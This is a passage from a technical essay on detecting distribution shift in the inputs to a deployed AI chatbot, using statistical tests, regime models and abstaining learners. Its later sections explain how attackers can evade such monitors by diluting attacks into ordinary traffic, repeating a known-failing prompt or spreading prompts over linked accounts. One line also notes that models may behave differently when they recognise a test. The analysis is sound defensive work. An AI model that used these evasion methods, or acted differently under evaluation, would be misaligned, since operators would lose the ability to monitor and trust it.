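so 1,000 observations determine the mean only as precisely as about 53 independent ones would. This smaller number is the effective sample size.

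JSD has the same problem. Its chi-square threshold is based on how much the bin shares vary by chance, and dependence multiplies that variance. Bin counts are less strongly correlated than the values, so the factor is smaller than 19. For a Gaussian series split into two bins at the median, it is about 13. The usual 5% threshold would then raise a false alarm in about 59% of comparisons.

In financial returns, the correlation is mostly in the size of the moves, and it can look too small to matter. Suppose large moves occur on 2% of days in calm spells and 18% of days in turbulent ones, and each spell lasts 50 days on average. The correlation between one day and the next is only 0.07, but it fades slowly, so its effect accumulates over many days. A trading year of 252 days then estimates the frequency of large moves only as precisely as 62 independent days would, and comparing two well-separated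 years gives a false alarm 33% of the time.

Wong and colleagues assumed uncorrelated movements when they segmented the Dow Jones index, although they note that real financial series are correlated on several time scales. They argue that the correlation affects only the statistical significance of the breaks. That is a fair defence when the goal is to find the largest breaks, but an alarm threshold depends on significance. Moore (1982), in *The Effect of Dependence on Chi Squared Tests of Fit*, proved a related result for tests of whether data follow a specified normal distribution. Positive correlation and lack of normality have the same effect on the statistic, so the test can't distinguish them.

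For a chatbot, the correlation comes mainly from messages sent by the same user. If each user sends k messages and any two of them have correlation c, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)c. With ten messages per user and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so a sample of 1,000 messages is equivalent to about 357 independent ones. A ten-bin test at the 5% level that treats all 1,000 as independent raises false alarms in 74% of comparisons.

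This calculation assumes that the reference and the window contain different users. If the same users appear in both and send the same number of messages in each, their preferences cancel out and the factor drops to 0.8, which makes the usual threshold slightly too high. The correction depends on which users are in the samples, so an operator can't look it up in a table.

Real traffic is often far more concentrated than ten messages per user. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied requests to Alibaba's cloud service and found that 29 of one model's 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. If each client sent only one kind of request, even a billion requests would give no better an estimate of the mix than 36 independent clients would. The largest clients were mostly stable except in how much they sent, and their changing volumes largely explained the shifts in overall traffic.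 Average input length varied by a factor of up to 1.63 within a day.

One client can therefore set off an alarm without sending anything new. Suppose it sends 10% of all messages, all in a category that no other client uses, and then doubles its volume. Its share rises to 18%, and the JSD is 0.007 nats, above the 0.0042 threshold for ten bins and 1,000 inputs in each sample. The traffic has shifted, but the evaluators already know how the model handles these messages.

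### Shuffling blocks and users instead of messages

Shuffling single inputs in a permutation test destroys the dependence that the threshold needs to allow for, so the test can still raise too many false alarms. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, tested this with the kernel statistic MMD. They drew pairs of 500-value samples from the same distribution using a Gibbs sampler, which generates each value from the previous one. At the 5% level, the permutation test wrongly found a difference in 68% of the pairs, compared with 4% when both samples consisted of independent draws.

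Their alternative, the wild bootstrap, keeps the data in order. It multiplies each observation's contribution to the statistic by a random weight, with similar weights for neighbouring observations, and repeats this many times to estimate how the statistic varies when nothing has changed. The best version rejected 6% of the Gibbs pairs and the others 10–11%. On synthetic sounds, the permutation test rejected at least 96% of identical pairs, and the wild bootstrap still rejected 11–15%. *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016) reports that, in a test for interactions among three series of 1,000 observations, false positives from permutation grew with the dependence, while those from the wild bootstrap stayed at the intended level.

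For JSD, a simpler method is to shuffle blocks:

1. Cut the reference and the window into consecutive blocks, each longer than the dependence lasts.
2. Pool the blocks and deal them at random into a new reference and a new window.
3. Compute JSD, and repeat to get the threshold.

Grouping data into blocks leaves few units to permute. With three blocks on each side, there are only 20 ways to assign them, and because JSD is symmetric, every value occurs twice. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 10%, so no shift, however large, can be significant at the 5% level. Adjusting the statistic instead avoids this limit. Elsinger reports in *Serial Correlation in Contingency Tables* that a simple correction to Pearson's statistic works reasonably well for testing whether two serially dependent categorical series are related.

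All of these corrections require the dependence between observations to weaken as the time between them grows. *Kernel Two-Sample and Independence Tests for Non-Stationary Random Processes* (2020) describes the wild bootstrap as assuming that, in a series whose distribution doesn't change, observations separated by more than some time lag are independent. A regime that lasts longer than the window breaks that assumption.

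Time blocks also handle dependence among a user's requests poorly. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models. Around 80% of a user's repeat requests to the same model arrived within 10 seconds, so blocks of a few minutes would keep most bursts whole. But *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months and found that their habits hardly changed. A block long enough to contain such lasting dependence would be longer than the whole record. It makes more sense to treat each user as a block and shuffle users.

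Keeping one message per user is even easier, but it measures what the typical user asks rather than the traffic as a whole. Programming made up 5.1% of conversations among the least active Copilot users and 8.9% among the most active, so a sample with one message per user would understate programming's share of the traffic.

User identifiers can also fail to reveal the dependence at all. WildChat, a public log of conversations, has huge spikes in daily conversations and distinct IP addresses. Hicke and Tomlinson traced these spikes to large numbers of prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation. Nixon and colleagues saw many users of one popular model become active at the same times, and suggest that some may be linked accounts that spread traffic to stay under the platform's limits. In such cases the operator has to group prompts by template.

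### Regimes pooled in one reference

Correcting for dependence gives a better threshold for testing whether two distributions are the same. But if the data alternate between regimes, the distributions often differ even when nothing new has happened.

Suppose the reference covers two regimes that share no bins, each supplying half of the data, and the evaluators have tested the model on both. When one regime returns and fills a whole window, JSD is 0.216 nats, about fifty times the threshold for ten bins and 1,000 inputs per sample. The rarer the regime was in the reference, the higher it scores:

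| Returning regime's share of the reference | JSD when it fills the window |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.216 nats |
| 25% | 0.380 nats |
| 10% | 0.526 nats |
| 0% (a new regime) | 0.693 nats |

If a bank's reference data include one crisis in ten years, the next crisis would therefore produce a reading of 0.526 even if it were identical to the last. Comparing each year with the one before, as Noguer i Alonso did for the S&P 500, has the same weakness, because a second crisis scores high after a calm year whether or not it resembles the first.

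The most predictable regimes in AI traffic follow the calendar. Nixon and colleagues found daily and weekly cycles in request volume throughout the year, with most traffic on weekday afternoons and evenings in Universal Time. But *FineServe* (2026), which covers 1.48 billion requests to another multi-model platform, found no pronounced daily pattern in volume and attributes this to the platform's global reach. Volume can double without any change in what people ask, so an operator should also check whether the mix of requests follows the cycle.

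The obvious repair is to keep one reference per regime and raise an alarm only if the window is far from all of them. This has three costs:

- Each reference is smaller and so noisier. Splitting 1,000 reference inputs between two regimes raises the ten-bin threshold for a window of 1,000 from 0.0042 to 0.0063 nats.
- A window that straddles a switch matches neither regime. If they share no bins, an even mixture is 0.216 nats from each. Measuring the distance to the closest mixture of the references fixes this.
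- The monitor won't notice a familiar regime at the wrong time, such as weekend traffic on a Tuesday.

When the calendar defines the regimes, the last problem disappears, because the operator can compare each Saturday only with other Saturdays. The operator also can't change the calendar afterward to explain away an unwelcome result.

### Identifying the current regime

Analysts have to infer market regimes because regimes don't change on a set schedule. A regime-switching model treats each regime as a hidden state with its own distribution of observations and fixed probabilities of moving to other states. Wong and colleagues credit the economist James Hamilton, among others, with using such a model to find switches between high and low growth in US national output.

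The program updates its probabilities after each observation, as in Bayesian online detection, but here they are the probabilities of being in each state. Suppose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% in the calm state and 3% in the turbulent state, and the probability that today is turbulent is 5% before the market opens. A 4% move is about 400 times as likely in the turbulent state, so the probability rises to 96%. A 2% move is only twice as likely, so the probability rises to 9%. If the daily chance of switching is 2% from calm to turbulent and 5% the other way, it takes five 2% moves in a row for turbulence to become more likely than not.

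During those five days, the monitor compares the data with the wrong reference. Some regimes don't last that long. The shortest crashes in Wong and colleagues' analysis of the Dow Jones index lasted between 10 and 40 half-hours of trading, or one to three days.

A busy chatbot can identify regimes much faster because it has more data. Suppose messages about account access make up 30% of normal traffic and 80% of traffic during an outage. Each message during an outage provides 0.53 nats of evidence on average, so about 13 messages would raise the odds of an outage from 1:999 to even. They would provide far less evidence if they all came from one frustrated customer.

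A model with only known states will assign every window to one of them, even if none fits well. To detect a new regime, the analyst can add a state with a broad distribution that fits no window especially well. This state becomes the most probable only when all the known states predict poorly.

The data don't determine the right number of regimes. Wong and colleagues sorted their 116 or 119 segments into five to seven groups, depending on the level of detail, and distinguished them mainly by volatility. They add that Hamilton assumed two phases for national output, while a later study of monetary policy assumed four. Using too few regimes brings back the problem of the pooled reference, while using too many turns every unusual month into its own regime, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

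This problem is worse because Wong and colleagues clustered the whole record from 1997 to 2008 at once, so the label for mid-2007 depends on what happened in 2008. They name the 1997 Asian crisis as the trigger for the high-volatility phase that began in mid-1998, and a correction in the Chinese markets in May 2006 as the trigger for the one that began in mid-2007. Both triggers came about a year before the phase they supposedly started. Two cases chosen after the outcome was known can suggest a hypothesis, but they aren't evidence that a monitor could have given a year's warning.

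An AI operator can guard against hindsight by settling the list of regimes before looking at the new window of data. The operator should also not suppress alarms for a regime until evaluators have tested the model on it. Otherwise, a new kind of traffic will be classed as normal just because it has lasted a few weeks.

### References that move with the data

Many monitors compare each week with the week before, so nobody has to choose a regime as the reference. This rolling reference adapts to new conditions, but it also adapts to gradual change that someone ought to investigate.

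When the mean of a normal distribution shifts by a small δ standard deviations, JSD is about δ²/8 nats. If the mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations a week, JSD between consecutive weeks is therefore about 0.0000125 nats. With 1,000 inputs a week, comparing consecutive weeks raises alarms no more often than if nothing had changed. Detecting one such step reliably would take about 312,000 inputs in each week. After 100 weeks the mean has moved by a full standard deviation, and JSD between the first week and the last is about 0.11 nats. Comparing each week with the first would have had an 80% chance of detecting the drift by about week 18.

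Copilot's traffic drifted similarly. Hicke and Tomlinson report that simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2% between April and September 2024, or about half a percentage point a week. A weekly change of that size gives a JSD of 0.000013 nats, a tenth of the two-bin threshold for their weekly sample of about 7,000 conversations. Between the first ten days and the last ten, the JSD is 0.0089 nats, more than 90 times the threshold for samples of 10,000.

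The drift came mostly from newcomers with different habits, since existing users hardly changed. By examining continuing and new users separately, the operator would have seen this and known which conversations to read. Splitting traffic by joining date can also reveal changes hidden in the total. On the platform Nixon and colleagues studied, typical prompt length stayed broadly stable for a year, although newer users tended to write longer prompts.

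No single window length suits every speed of change, because large windows can miss rapid changes and small ones can miss gradual changes (*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, 2026). *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) shows that where the analyst splits the record also matters. If a mean rises steadily and the record is split in half, the averages of the two halves differ by only half the total rise. A sensible compromise is to keep several reference periods, such as last week, last quarter and the evaluation period, and divide the false-alarm rate among them. A CUSUM that compares each week with a fixed reference would also accumulate the small steps of a gradual change.

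### Changes that two adjacent windows cannot detect

A rolling reference can also miss large changes, if they repeat with the right period. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out exactly which changes each arrangement of windows fails to detect. For two adjacent windows of length L that slide along the data together, the hidden changes are those that repeat with period L. This is true of any measure of difference, including JSD and MMD, and with unlimited data. The proof needs little more than averages:

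1. Pick any kind of input, such as coding requests, and let f(t) be its share of traffic at time t. Its share in a window is the average of f over that window.
2. Suppose f repeats with period L. A window of length L then covers exactly one cycle wherever it starts, so its average is always the same. This applies to every kind of input, so both windows have the same distribution, and the divergence between identical distributions is zero.
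3. Now suppose instead that the two windows always have equal averages. Slide both forward slightly from a boundary at time t. The left window gains f(t) and loses f(t − L), while the right one gains f(t + L) and loses f(t). The averages stay equal only if f(t) − f(t − L) = f(t + L) − f(t).
4. So f changes by the same amount from each cycle to the next. If that amount were not zero, the share would eventually fall below 0% or rise above 100%. It must be zero, which means f repeats with period L.

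Suppose coding makes up 20% of a chatbot's requests on weekdays and 60% at weekends. With one-day windows, JSD jumps to 0.086 nats every Friday and Sunday night. With one-week windows, the coding share is always 31.4%, whichever day the window starts, so JSD is zero.

Step 4 relies on an infinitely long record. In a finite record, a gradual change can also stay hidden if its increases and decreases cancel out within each cycle. For example, if coding requests gradually moved from Mondays to Thursdays over many weeks, one-week windows would not show the change.

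Other arrangements miss fewer changes. A monitor with a fixed reference misses changes that repeat once per window length if their average equals the reference's. If the reference instead grows to include all past data, the monitor misses only changes during the initial period, and only if the data afterwards stay constant at that period's average. Monitors that move forward a whole batch at a time can miss any change within a batch.

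Hinder and colleagues built artificial streams of 1,000 points to test these predictions. They slid a window of 100 points along each stream, used a permutation test with MMD, and recorded the smallest p-value. The table gives the 10th to 90th percentile range of that p-value over 500 runs. All five streams contain real changes, so a working detector should give a value near zero.

| Stream | Sliding reference | Fixed reference, 100 points | Fixed reference, 150 points | Growing reference, from 100 points |
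|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 0.27–0.39 | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Irregular for 100 points, then constant | 0.00 | 0.31–0.59 | 0.31–0.54 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Irregular for 150 points, then constant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.00 |
| Irregular for 100 points, then periodic | 0.00 | 0.26–0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Irregular for 150 points, then periodic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22–0.65 | 0.00 |

The results matched the theory with one exception. The hidden changes even looked more stable than no change, since the smallest of many p-values would normally be well below 0.2 even without a change. This is probably because every window in the streams had exactly the same mix, without the usual sampling noise. Real cycles are less exact, and Hinder and colleagues acknowledge that their constructions might be numerically unstable.

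They also used the blind spot to detect a leak in a water network, where leaks change the pressure but so do daily and weekly cycles in demand. Their detector flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, and mainly the leak when it used one-week windows. They tried 6½-day windows as well, to check that an unstable algorithm had not caused the difference. They tested this on one network, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot with a strong weekly cycle, where a one-week window is a simple way to stop weekend alarms.

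One-week windows also hide anything else that repeats weekly. If an automated job begins sending untested requests every Sunday night, they can detect its arrival, but once both windows contain a Sunday run, the divergence returns to zero. Adding a second window length leaves fewer changes hidden. A change hidden from both seven-day and five-day windows must repeat every seven days and every five, and therefore every day, because three fives minus two sevens is one. Hinder and colleagues note that methods that test for any change within a single window do not miss recurring changes in this way, though they would presumably flag every weekend again.

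### What can be tested when change is normal

Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that drift detection is ill-posed. An alarm shows that the chosen windows differ, but in practice people usually can't verify whether the underlying process changed. On 11 real or partly real data streams, they also found that ordinary models, some of them retrained at fixed intervals, often predicted better than models that adapted when a detector raised an alarm.

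The experiment is a good argument against using drift alarms to schedule retraining. It is less relevant to monitoring an AI system for untested inputs, where an alarm is meant to get someone to look at the traffic. The objection about verification is also weaker for this use, because an investigator can read the prompts.

The criticism does show that "nothing has changed" is the wrong null hypothesis for data that always change, but narrower hypotheses remain testable. For example, an operator can test whether this Saturday resembles earlier ones by computing how far each Saturday is from the rest. If Saturdays are otherwise interchangeable, this test needs no assumption about dependence within a day. However, its sample size is the number of Saturdays. The newest of 20 interchangeable Saturdays has a 1 in 20 chance of being the most unusual, so the operator needs at least 19 earlier ones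 to detect a shift at the 5% level, however many million messages each contains.

Regimes that do not follow a calendar provide even fewer examples. Wong and colleagues' record of the Dow Jones index covers more than eleven years but contains only two long high-volatility phases, far too few to test whether such phases have become more frequent. Having so few examples also limits any claim that the list of regimes is complete. If an operator has seen ten separate regimes begin, all of known types, up to 26% of future regimes could still be of a new type, at 95% confidence and assuming that regimes arrive independently.

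Checking coverage doesn't require stable traffic. Whether a request belongs to a category with no test items depends on that request and the evaluation set, so the operator can count such requests in any regime and at any point in a cycle. Dependence still matters when extrapolating from the count. If one agent sends 500 such requests, they are weak evidence about what other users will send, but they do show that the model received 500 requests of kinds it hadn't been tested on.

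## When someone chooses the inputs

The power calculations so far give the chance that a test detects a fixed shift, such as a quarter of a standard deviation. They assume that the shift doesn't depend on the monitor, just as a market crash doesn't depend on which statistic a bank uses to detect it. But someone who wants an AI system to fail can study how the system and its monitor respond, then choose the shift. The relevant figure is then the test's power against the attacker's best choice. If attackers can match ordinary traffic on whatever summary the monitor uses, that power is no higher than the false-alarm rate, however much data the operator collects.

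*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three features that distinguish "adversarial drift" from ordinary drift. Only the malicious inputs change, the change depends on the deployed model because attackers study it before trying to get past it, and attackers want the model to fail. Most drift detectors don't use these features. They treat drift as independent of the model, and those that work without labels react to harmless and harmful changes alike.

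### How closely financial cases match an attack on an AI system

| Case | Who changes behaviour | Do they respond to the model? | Do they want it to fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market regime | Much of the market | Mostly not | No |
| Card fraud | Fraudsters | Yes | Yes |
| Gaming a credit score | Applicants or lenders who stand to gain | Yes | No, they want approval |
| Adjusting to a new economic policy | Everyone the policy affects | Yes, to the policy | No |
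| Attack on an AI system | Attackers | Yes | Yes |

Card fraud is the closest match, but banks get better feedback than chatbot operators do. A cardholder who disputes a charge gives the bank a labelled example of fraud, whereas a user who gets forbidden help from a chatbot has no reason to report it.

Gaming a credit score is a looser match, because defaults are only a side effect, but it shows how a model can fail while its inputs look fine. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied securitised subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. As lenders sold on more of their loans, they had an incentive to make loans that rated high on the characteristics they reported to investors, even if unreported information pointed to a worse borrower. Over time, they began to set interest rates only on the reported characteristics. A monitor of those characteristics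 could have missed the change or shown it as an improvement in borrowers.

Economists know the general problem as the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) objected to using a model fitted under one economic policy to predict the results of another. The prediction is only valid if the model's equations stay the same under both policies. But the equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. For example, a government that saw inflation accompany booms might conclude that permanent inflation would bring a permanent boom, but people would come to expect the inflation and adjust their prices and wages.

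Lucas adds that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can evaluate policies. By the same reasoning, a monitor's good record on past traffic is weak evidence of how it will perform once attackers adapt to it. Evaluation results are similarly weaker evidence if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

The parallel has limits. Estrella and Fuhrer, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Boston, explain that the critique applies when people look ahead and can observe that the policy rule has changed. Attackers can see a model's replies but usually not the monitor's threshold. Keeping the threshold secret gives some protection until attackers infer it from which accounts the operator blocks. Lucas was also describing a whole population that adapts, usually slowly. A divergence test is more likely to detect that than a change by a few attackers.

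### An attack of one prompt in a thousand

Suppose a monitor sorts prompts into ten bins, each with 10% of ordinary traffic. Then one prompt in 1,000 becomes an attack, and all the attacks fall in the first bin.

1. The first bin's share becomes 0.999 × 10% + 0.1%, or 10.09%. Each of the others falls to 9.99%.
2. JSD is about ⅛ × (0.0009² + 9 × 0.0001²)/0.1, or 0.0000011 nats.
3. An 80% chance of detection at the 5% level requires 3.9/JSD inputs in each sample, which is about 3.5 million.

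A chatbot that handles 5,000 messages a week would take more than 13 years to fill one such window, and by then it would have received about 3,500 attacks.

A service with millions of messages a day could fill the window quickly, but harmless changes in its traffic would trigger alarms. If the first bin's share rises to 10.2% because of a school holiday, for example, JSD is about five times as high as during the attack. With 3.5 million prompts in each sample, the test raises an alarm more than 99.9% of the time. Ordinary traffic often changes by more than this within a day, so nearly every comparison would raise an alarm, and the operator could not tell which alarms involved an attack.

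More generally, if attacks make up a share a of traffic and all fall in a bin whose normal share is π, then

JSD ≈ a²(1 − π)/(8π)

Because a is squared, attacks that are ten times rarer require a sample a hundred times larger. Attacks are also harder to detect in large bins. If the bin normally held half of all traffic, detecting an attack rate of one in 1,000 would take about 31 million prompts per window. If the attacks fell in all the bins in the same proportions as ordinary traffic, JSD would be zero.

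Attacks in a bin of their own are far easier to detect. JSD is then about half the attack share times ln 2, or 0.00035 nats, which is roughly 300 times as high. A JSD test over all eleven bins would need about 12,000 prompts in each sample. Flagging every prompt in the normally empty bin is simpler and has an 80% chance of catching at least one attack within about 1,600 prompts. However, the operator needs good evidence that the bin is normally empty. If none of 3,000 reference prompts fall in that bin, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that its normal share is below 0.1%.

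A finer representation can separate the attacks from other prompts, but the share of attacks still limits JSD. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, JSD can't exceed 0.00035 nats under any representation, because the other 999 prompts still follow the old distribution. That maximum is a twelfth of the ten-bin threshold for samples of 1,000.

### Why ordinary-looking inputs can do harm

Divergence measures suit credit monitoring partly because a lender's losses add up over thousands of loans, so one bad loan hardly matters. But an AI system can do serious harm with one reply, such as by sending a customer's records to a stranger. One prompt in a window of 1,000 changes a bin's share by 0.1 percentage points, much less than the 0.95 points or so by which sampling noise typically changes the share of a 10% bin.

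The harmful prompt may also look ordinary. In the invented evaluation of a bank's chatbot, the model failed 2% of billing questions. That rate applies to a billing question drawn at random, but an attacker who finds one that fails can send it repeatedly and succeed nearly every time. If these repeats make up 1% of 5,000 weekly messages, the known failure rate rises from 3.2% of traffic to about 4.2%. The JSD is 0.000007 nats, about a fiftieth of the 5% threshold for four bins and samples of that size. A coverage table would not help either, because billing has 300 test items. Reweighting them still gives a failure rate of about 3.2%.

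Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with handwritten letters in *Beyond Perturbations*. Their training data contained eight lower-case letters, and half of each test set was more of the same. The other half was capitals in one test set and, in the second, thousands of near-identical copies of a few letters that a classifier had misread. They tried SelectiveNet, a neural network that can decline to answer but judges each input separately. It rejected most of the capitals and had an error rate of 0.8%, but on the repeated letters its error rate was 77%.

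The 77% figure probably covers only the repeated letters. SelectiveNet rejected 24% of that test set and made almost no errors on ordinary letters, so at most about 66% of its answers on the full set could have been wrong. The contrast with the capitals is large under either reading.

Goldwasser and colleagues did better with a method that used the whole test set. They trained a classifier to tell training letters from test letters, then rejected the inputs it most confidently assigned to the test set. With a suitable threshold, the method made few errors on either test set and rejected few ordinary letters. It uses the classifier test for distribution shift to screen individual inputs. However, the copies made up half of the test set, so they were much easier to find than one attack in 1,000 inputs would be.

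*Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found that attackers can reduce the drift signal to some extent, but that attacks that evaded the classifier more often also tended to produce higher drift scores. If attackers imitated benign inputs perfectly, the defender could not separate the two using the existing features. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that defenders should prioritise preventing such imitation, even if doing so makes evasion slightly easier, because they can recover only from attacks they can still detect.

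### Learning that may abstain

No classifier can be accurate on arbitrary inputs if it has to answer every time. *Beyond Perturbations* therefore lets the learner abstain. The learner receives n labelled training inputs from a distribution P and n unlabelled test inputs, which an attacker may have chosen with full knowledge of the model. As *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) notes, rejecting everything avoids all errors and answering everything avoids all rejections, so the difficulty is to keep both low. The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

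1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Look for a rival classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat on the remaining inputs until no rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test set.

Errors provably stay low because the true labelling rule is one of the possible rivals, since it also agrees with h on the training data. If h were wrong on more than ε of the test set after the last step, the true rule would disagree with it that often, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm rejects few ordinary inputs because it never rejects a training input, and new ordinary inputs come from the same distribution.

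The price depends on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with nine features, d is 10. With high probability, the share of ordinary inputs that Rejectron rejects is at most about

(2d/ε) × log₂(2n)/n

With d = 10 and a million inputs in each sample, limiting errors to 5% of the test set wrongly rejects at most 0.8% of ordinary inputs. But if attacks are only 0.1% of traffic, a 5% error limit allows all of them to succeed. To guarantee that at least half of them fail, the error limit ε must be 0.05%, which raises the bound on wrongful rejections to 84%. Reducing that bound to about 10% takes ten million inputs in each sample. These are worst-case bounds and real performance may be better, but diluting attacks in ordinary traffic weakens this guarantee too.

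The guarantee also requires that the correct label for each input does not change and that the true rule belongs to the class of classifiers the learner considers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best classifier gets 1% of cases wrong, no learner can guarantee keeping both errors and rejections of ordinary inputs below about 3.5%. The operator also needs a batch of test inputs before deciding what to reject. For a live service, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the check afterwards, for example once a day, and having someone inspect the rejected inputs.

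None of this applies directly to a chatbot. The VC dimension of a large neural network can exceed its number of parameters, which makes the bound useless at realistic sample sizes. A prompt can also have many acceptable replies. The theory fits narrower tasks better, such as checking whether a small classifier correctly identifies dangerous requests.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject the entire test set instead. Their definition has two conditions, each of which must hold with high probability:

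- Soundness: if the learner accepts the test set, its classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of it.
- Completeness: if the test inputs follow the training distribution, the learner accepts.

Soundness means that acceptance here sets a limit on the model's errors, which a JSD below the threshold does not do.

Their main method checks whether averages of products of up to k features are close in the training and test data. If so, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and accepts the test data. This works when two low-degree polynomials, one always above the true rule and one always below it, are close together on the training distribution. The squared gap between them is a polynomial too, so if the averages are close, the gap is also small on the test data. The method doesn't need to establish that the two distributions are the same, which can take exponentially many samples in the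 number of features.

Klivans and colleagues assume nothing about the test data, but they require the training data to follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. Even then, some classes of rule are impractical to learn. They prove that for convex sets, any such learner needs time exponential in the number of features, while ordinary learning needs time exponential in roughly the square root of that number. And if no single classifier does well on both training and test data, the learner can't guarantee low error.

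Completeness covers only the case of no shift, but real traffic always changes. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, point out that the earlier algorithms could reject a test set over a shift much smaller than ε. Their algorithms accept shifts of up to roughly ε in total variation distance. They also give the first efficient algorithms for rejecting individual inputs, again for simple rules and convenient training distributions.

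*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) later extended testable learning to networks with one hidden layer. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) made rejecting individual inputs much faster for several classes of rules. For rules of the form "A and B, or C and D", it takes about as long as ordinary learning when the training inputs are uniformly distributed. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention to sequences of decisions, where the learner can stop and hand over to an expert.

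The assumptions about training data look hard to remove. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that without these assumptions, rejecting whole test sets is computationally as hard as rejecting individual inputs, which researchers already believed to be intractable even for linear classifiers. Linear classifiers become tractable again if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test set.

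### Attacks mixed into a live stream

Attacks on a deployed system arrive one at a time among ordinary inputs. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, study a learner that must answer or abstain on each input without knowing which inputs an attacker chose. A wrong answer always counts as an error, while abstaining counts as one only if the input was ordinary.

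Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* that a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can limit its mistakes over T inputs to d × ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3), with at most two wrongful abstentions on average. For d = 10 and a million inputs, that is at most 480 mistakes, however many of the inputs are attacks. A learner without this knowledge can balance mistakes against wrongful abstentions to keep their total on the order of √(dT), or about 3,200 in the same example, ignoring constants, and no such learner can do substantially better in the worst case.

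Edelman and Goel's proof for d = 1 shows where the errors come from. The attacker divides the stream into about √T blocks, each with its own distribution, and only one block consists of ordinary inputs. The learner can't tell which. Each time it abstains, it has roughly a 1 in √T chance of refusing an ordinary input. Each time it answers before the block's one useful example has appeared, it has a similar chance of being wrong. Over T inputs, either policy leads to about √T errors.

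This is a reason to keep a reference that attackers could not have influenced. A rolling reference can already miss changes that repeat with the window's length, and it could also let attackers shape what counts as normal. But even a clean sample gives incomplete knowledge of the distribution. Edelman and Goel note that the first algorithm of this kind needed exact answers about the distribution, and that estimating them directly would take a number of samples that grows as a power of T, with an exponent proportional to d.

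The guarantees for the learner with full knowledge assume that it sees the correct label after every input, which a chatbot operator rarely does. Blanchard and colleagues extend the guarantees for an unknown distribution to a learner that gets no label after abstaining, but their tight bound assumes that the attacker fixes every attack in advance. Their bound for linear classifiers against attackers who adapt includes a term of p⁵ × ln⁵(T), where p is the number of features and T is the number of inputs. With ten features and a million inputs, this term is far more than a million, so the bound guarantees nothing.

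### Screening prompts and grouping accounts

A screen that scores each prompt separately has the same chance of catching an attack however much other traffic there is. But diluting attacks with ordinary traffic lowers the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose the screen flags 90% of attacks and 1% of ordinary prompts. Among a million prompts that include 1,000 attacks, it flags 900 attacks and 9,990 ordinary prompts, so about 8% of its flags are correct. With only ten attacks in the million, fewer than 0.1% of its flags are correct. Like SelectiveNet, a screen can also miss ordinary-looking inputs on which the model happens to fail.

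Grouping prompts by account can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Suppose a poor screen flags half of attacks and 5% of ordinary prompts, and the operator reviews any account with at least 7 flags in 20 prompts. If an attacker sends 20 attacks from one account, the operator reviews that account 94% of the time. About one in 30,000 ordinary accounts would reach 7 flags in 20 prompts.

These figures assume that the screen's errors are independent, which is optimistic because one user's prompts tend to be alike. A nurse who often asks about overdoses might trigger the screen every day. *Beyond Perturbations* similarly warns that abstaining at different rates for different groups can be harmful. Attackers can also spread 20 prompts over 20 linked accounts, which leaves the operator with the single-prompt rates.

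Grouping similar prompts across accounts can find prompts that many accounts repeat. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that new examples close to one another can each look normal but be suspicious as a group. A popular template or a service outage also produces thousands of near-identical messages, so someone still has to read a sample from each group. An attack that succeeds with a single prompt leaves nothing to group, so the operator has to rely on the per-prompt screen and on limiting what the system can do.

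## Finding out whether a detected shift harms the model

A divergence alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but the operator needs to know whether the model now fails more often. A shift is harmful if it raises the failure rate by more than a tolerance fixed in advance, such as two percentage points. The size of the divergence is a poor guide to harm, because the inputs and the failure rate can change independently.

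### Shifts without harm, and harm without a shift

Suppose a bank's chatbot fails 2% of billing questions and 5% of account-access questions, and its traffic moves from an even split to 90% billing. The JSD between the old and new traffic is 0.102 nats, over a hundred times the 5% significance threshold for two bins and 1,000 inputs in each sample. Yet the overall failure rate falls from 3.5% to 2.3%, because more of the questions are about billing, which the chatbot handles better.

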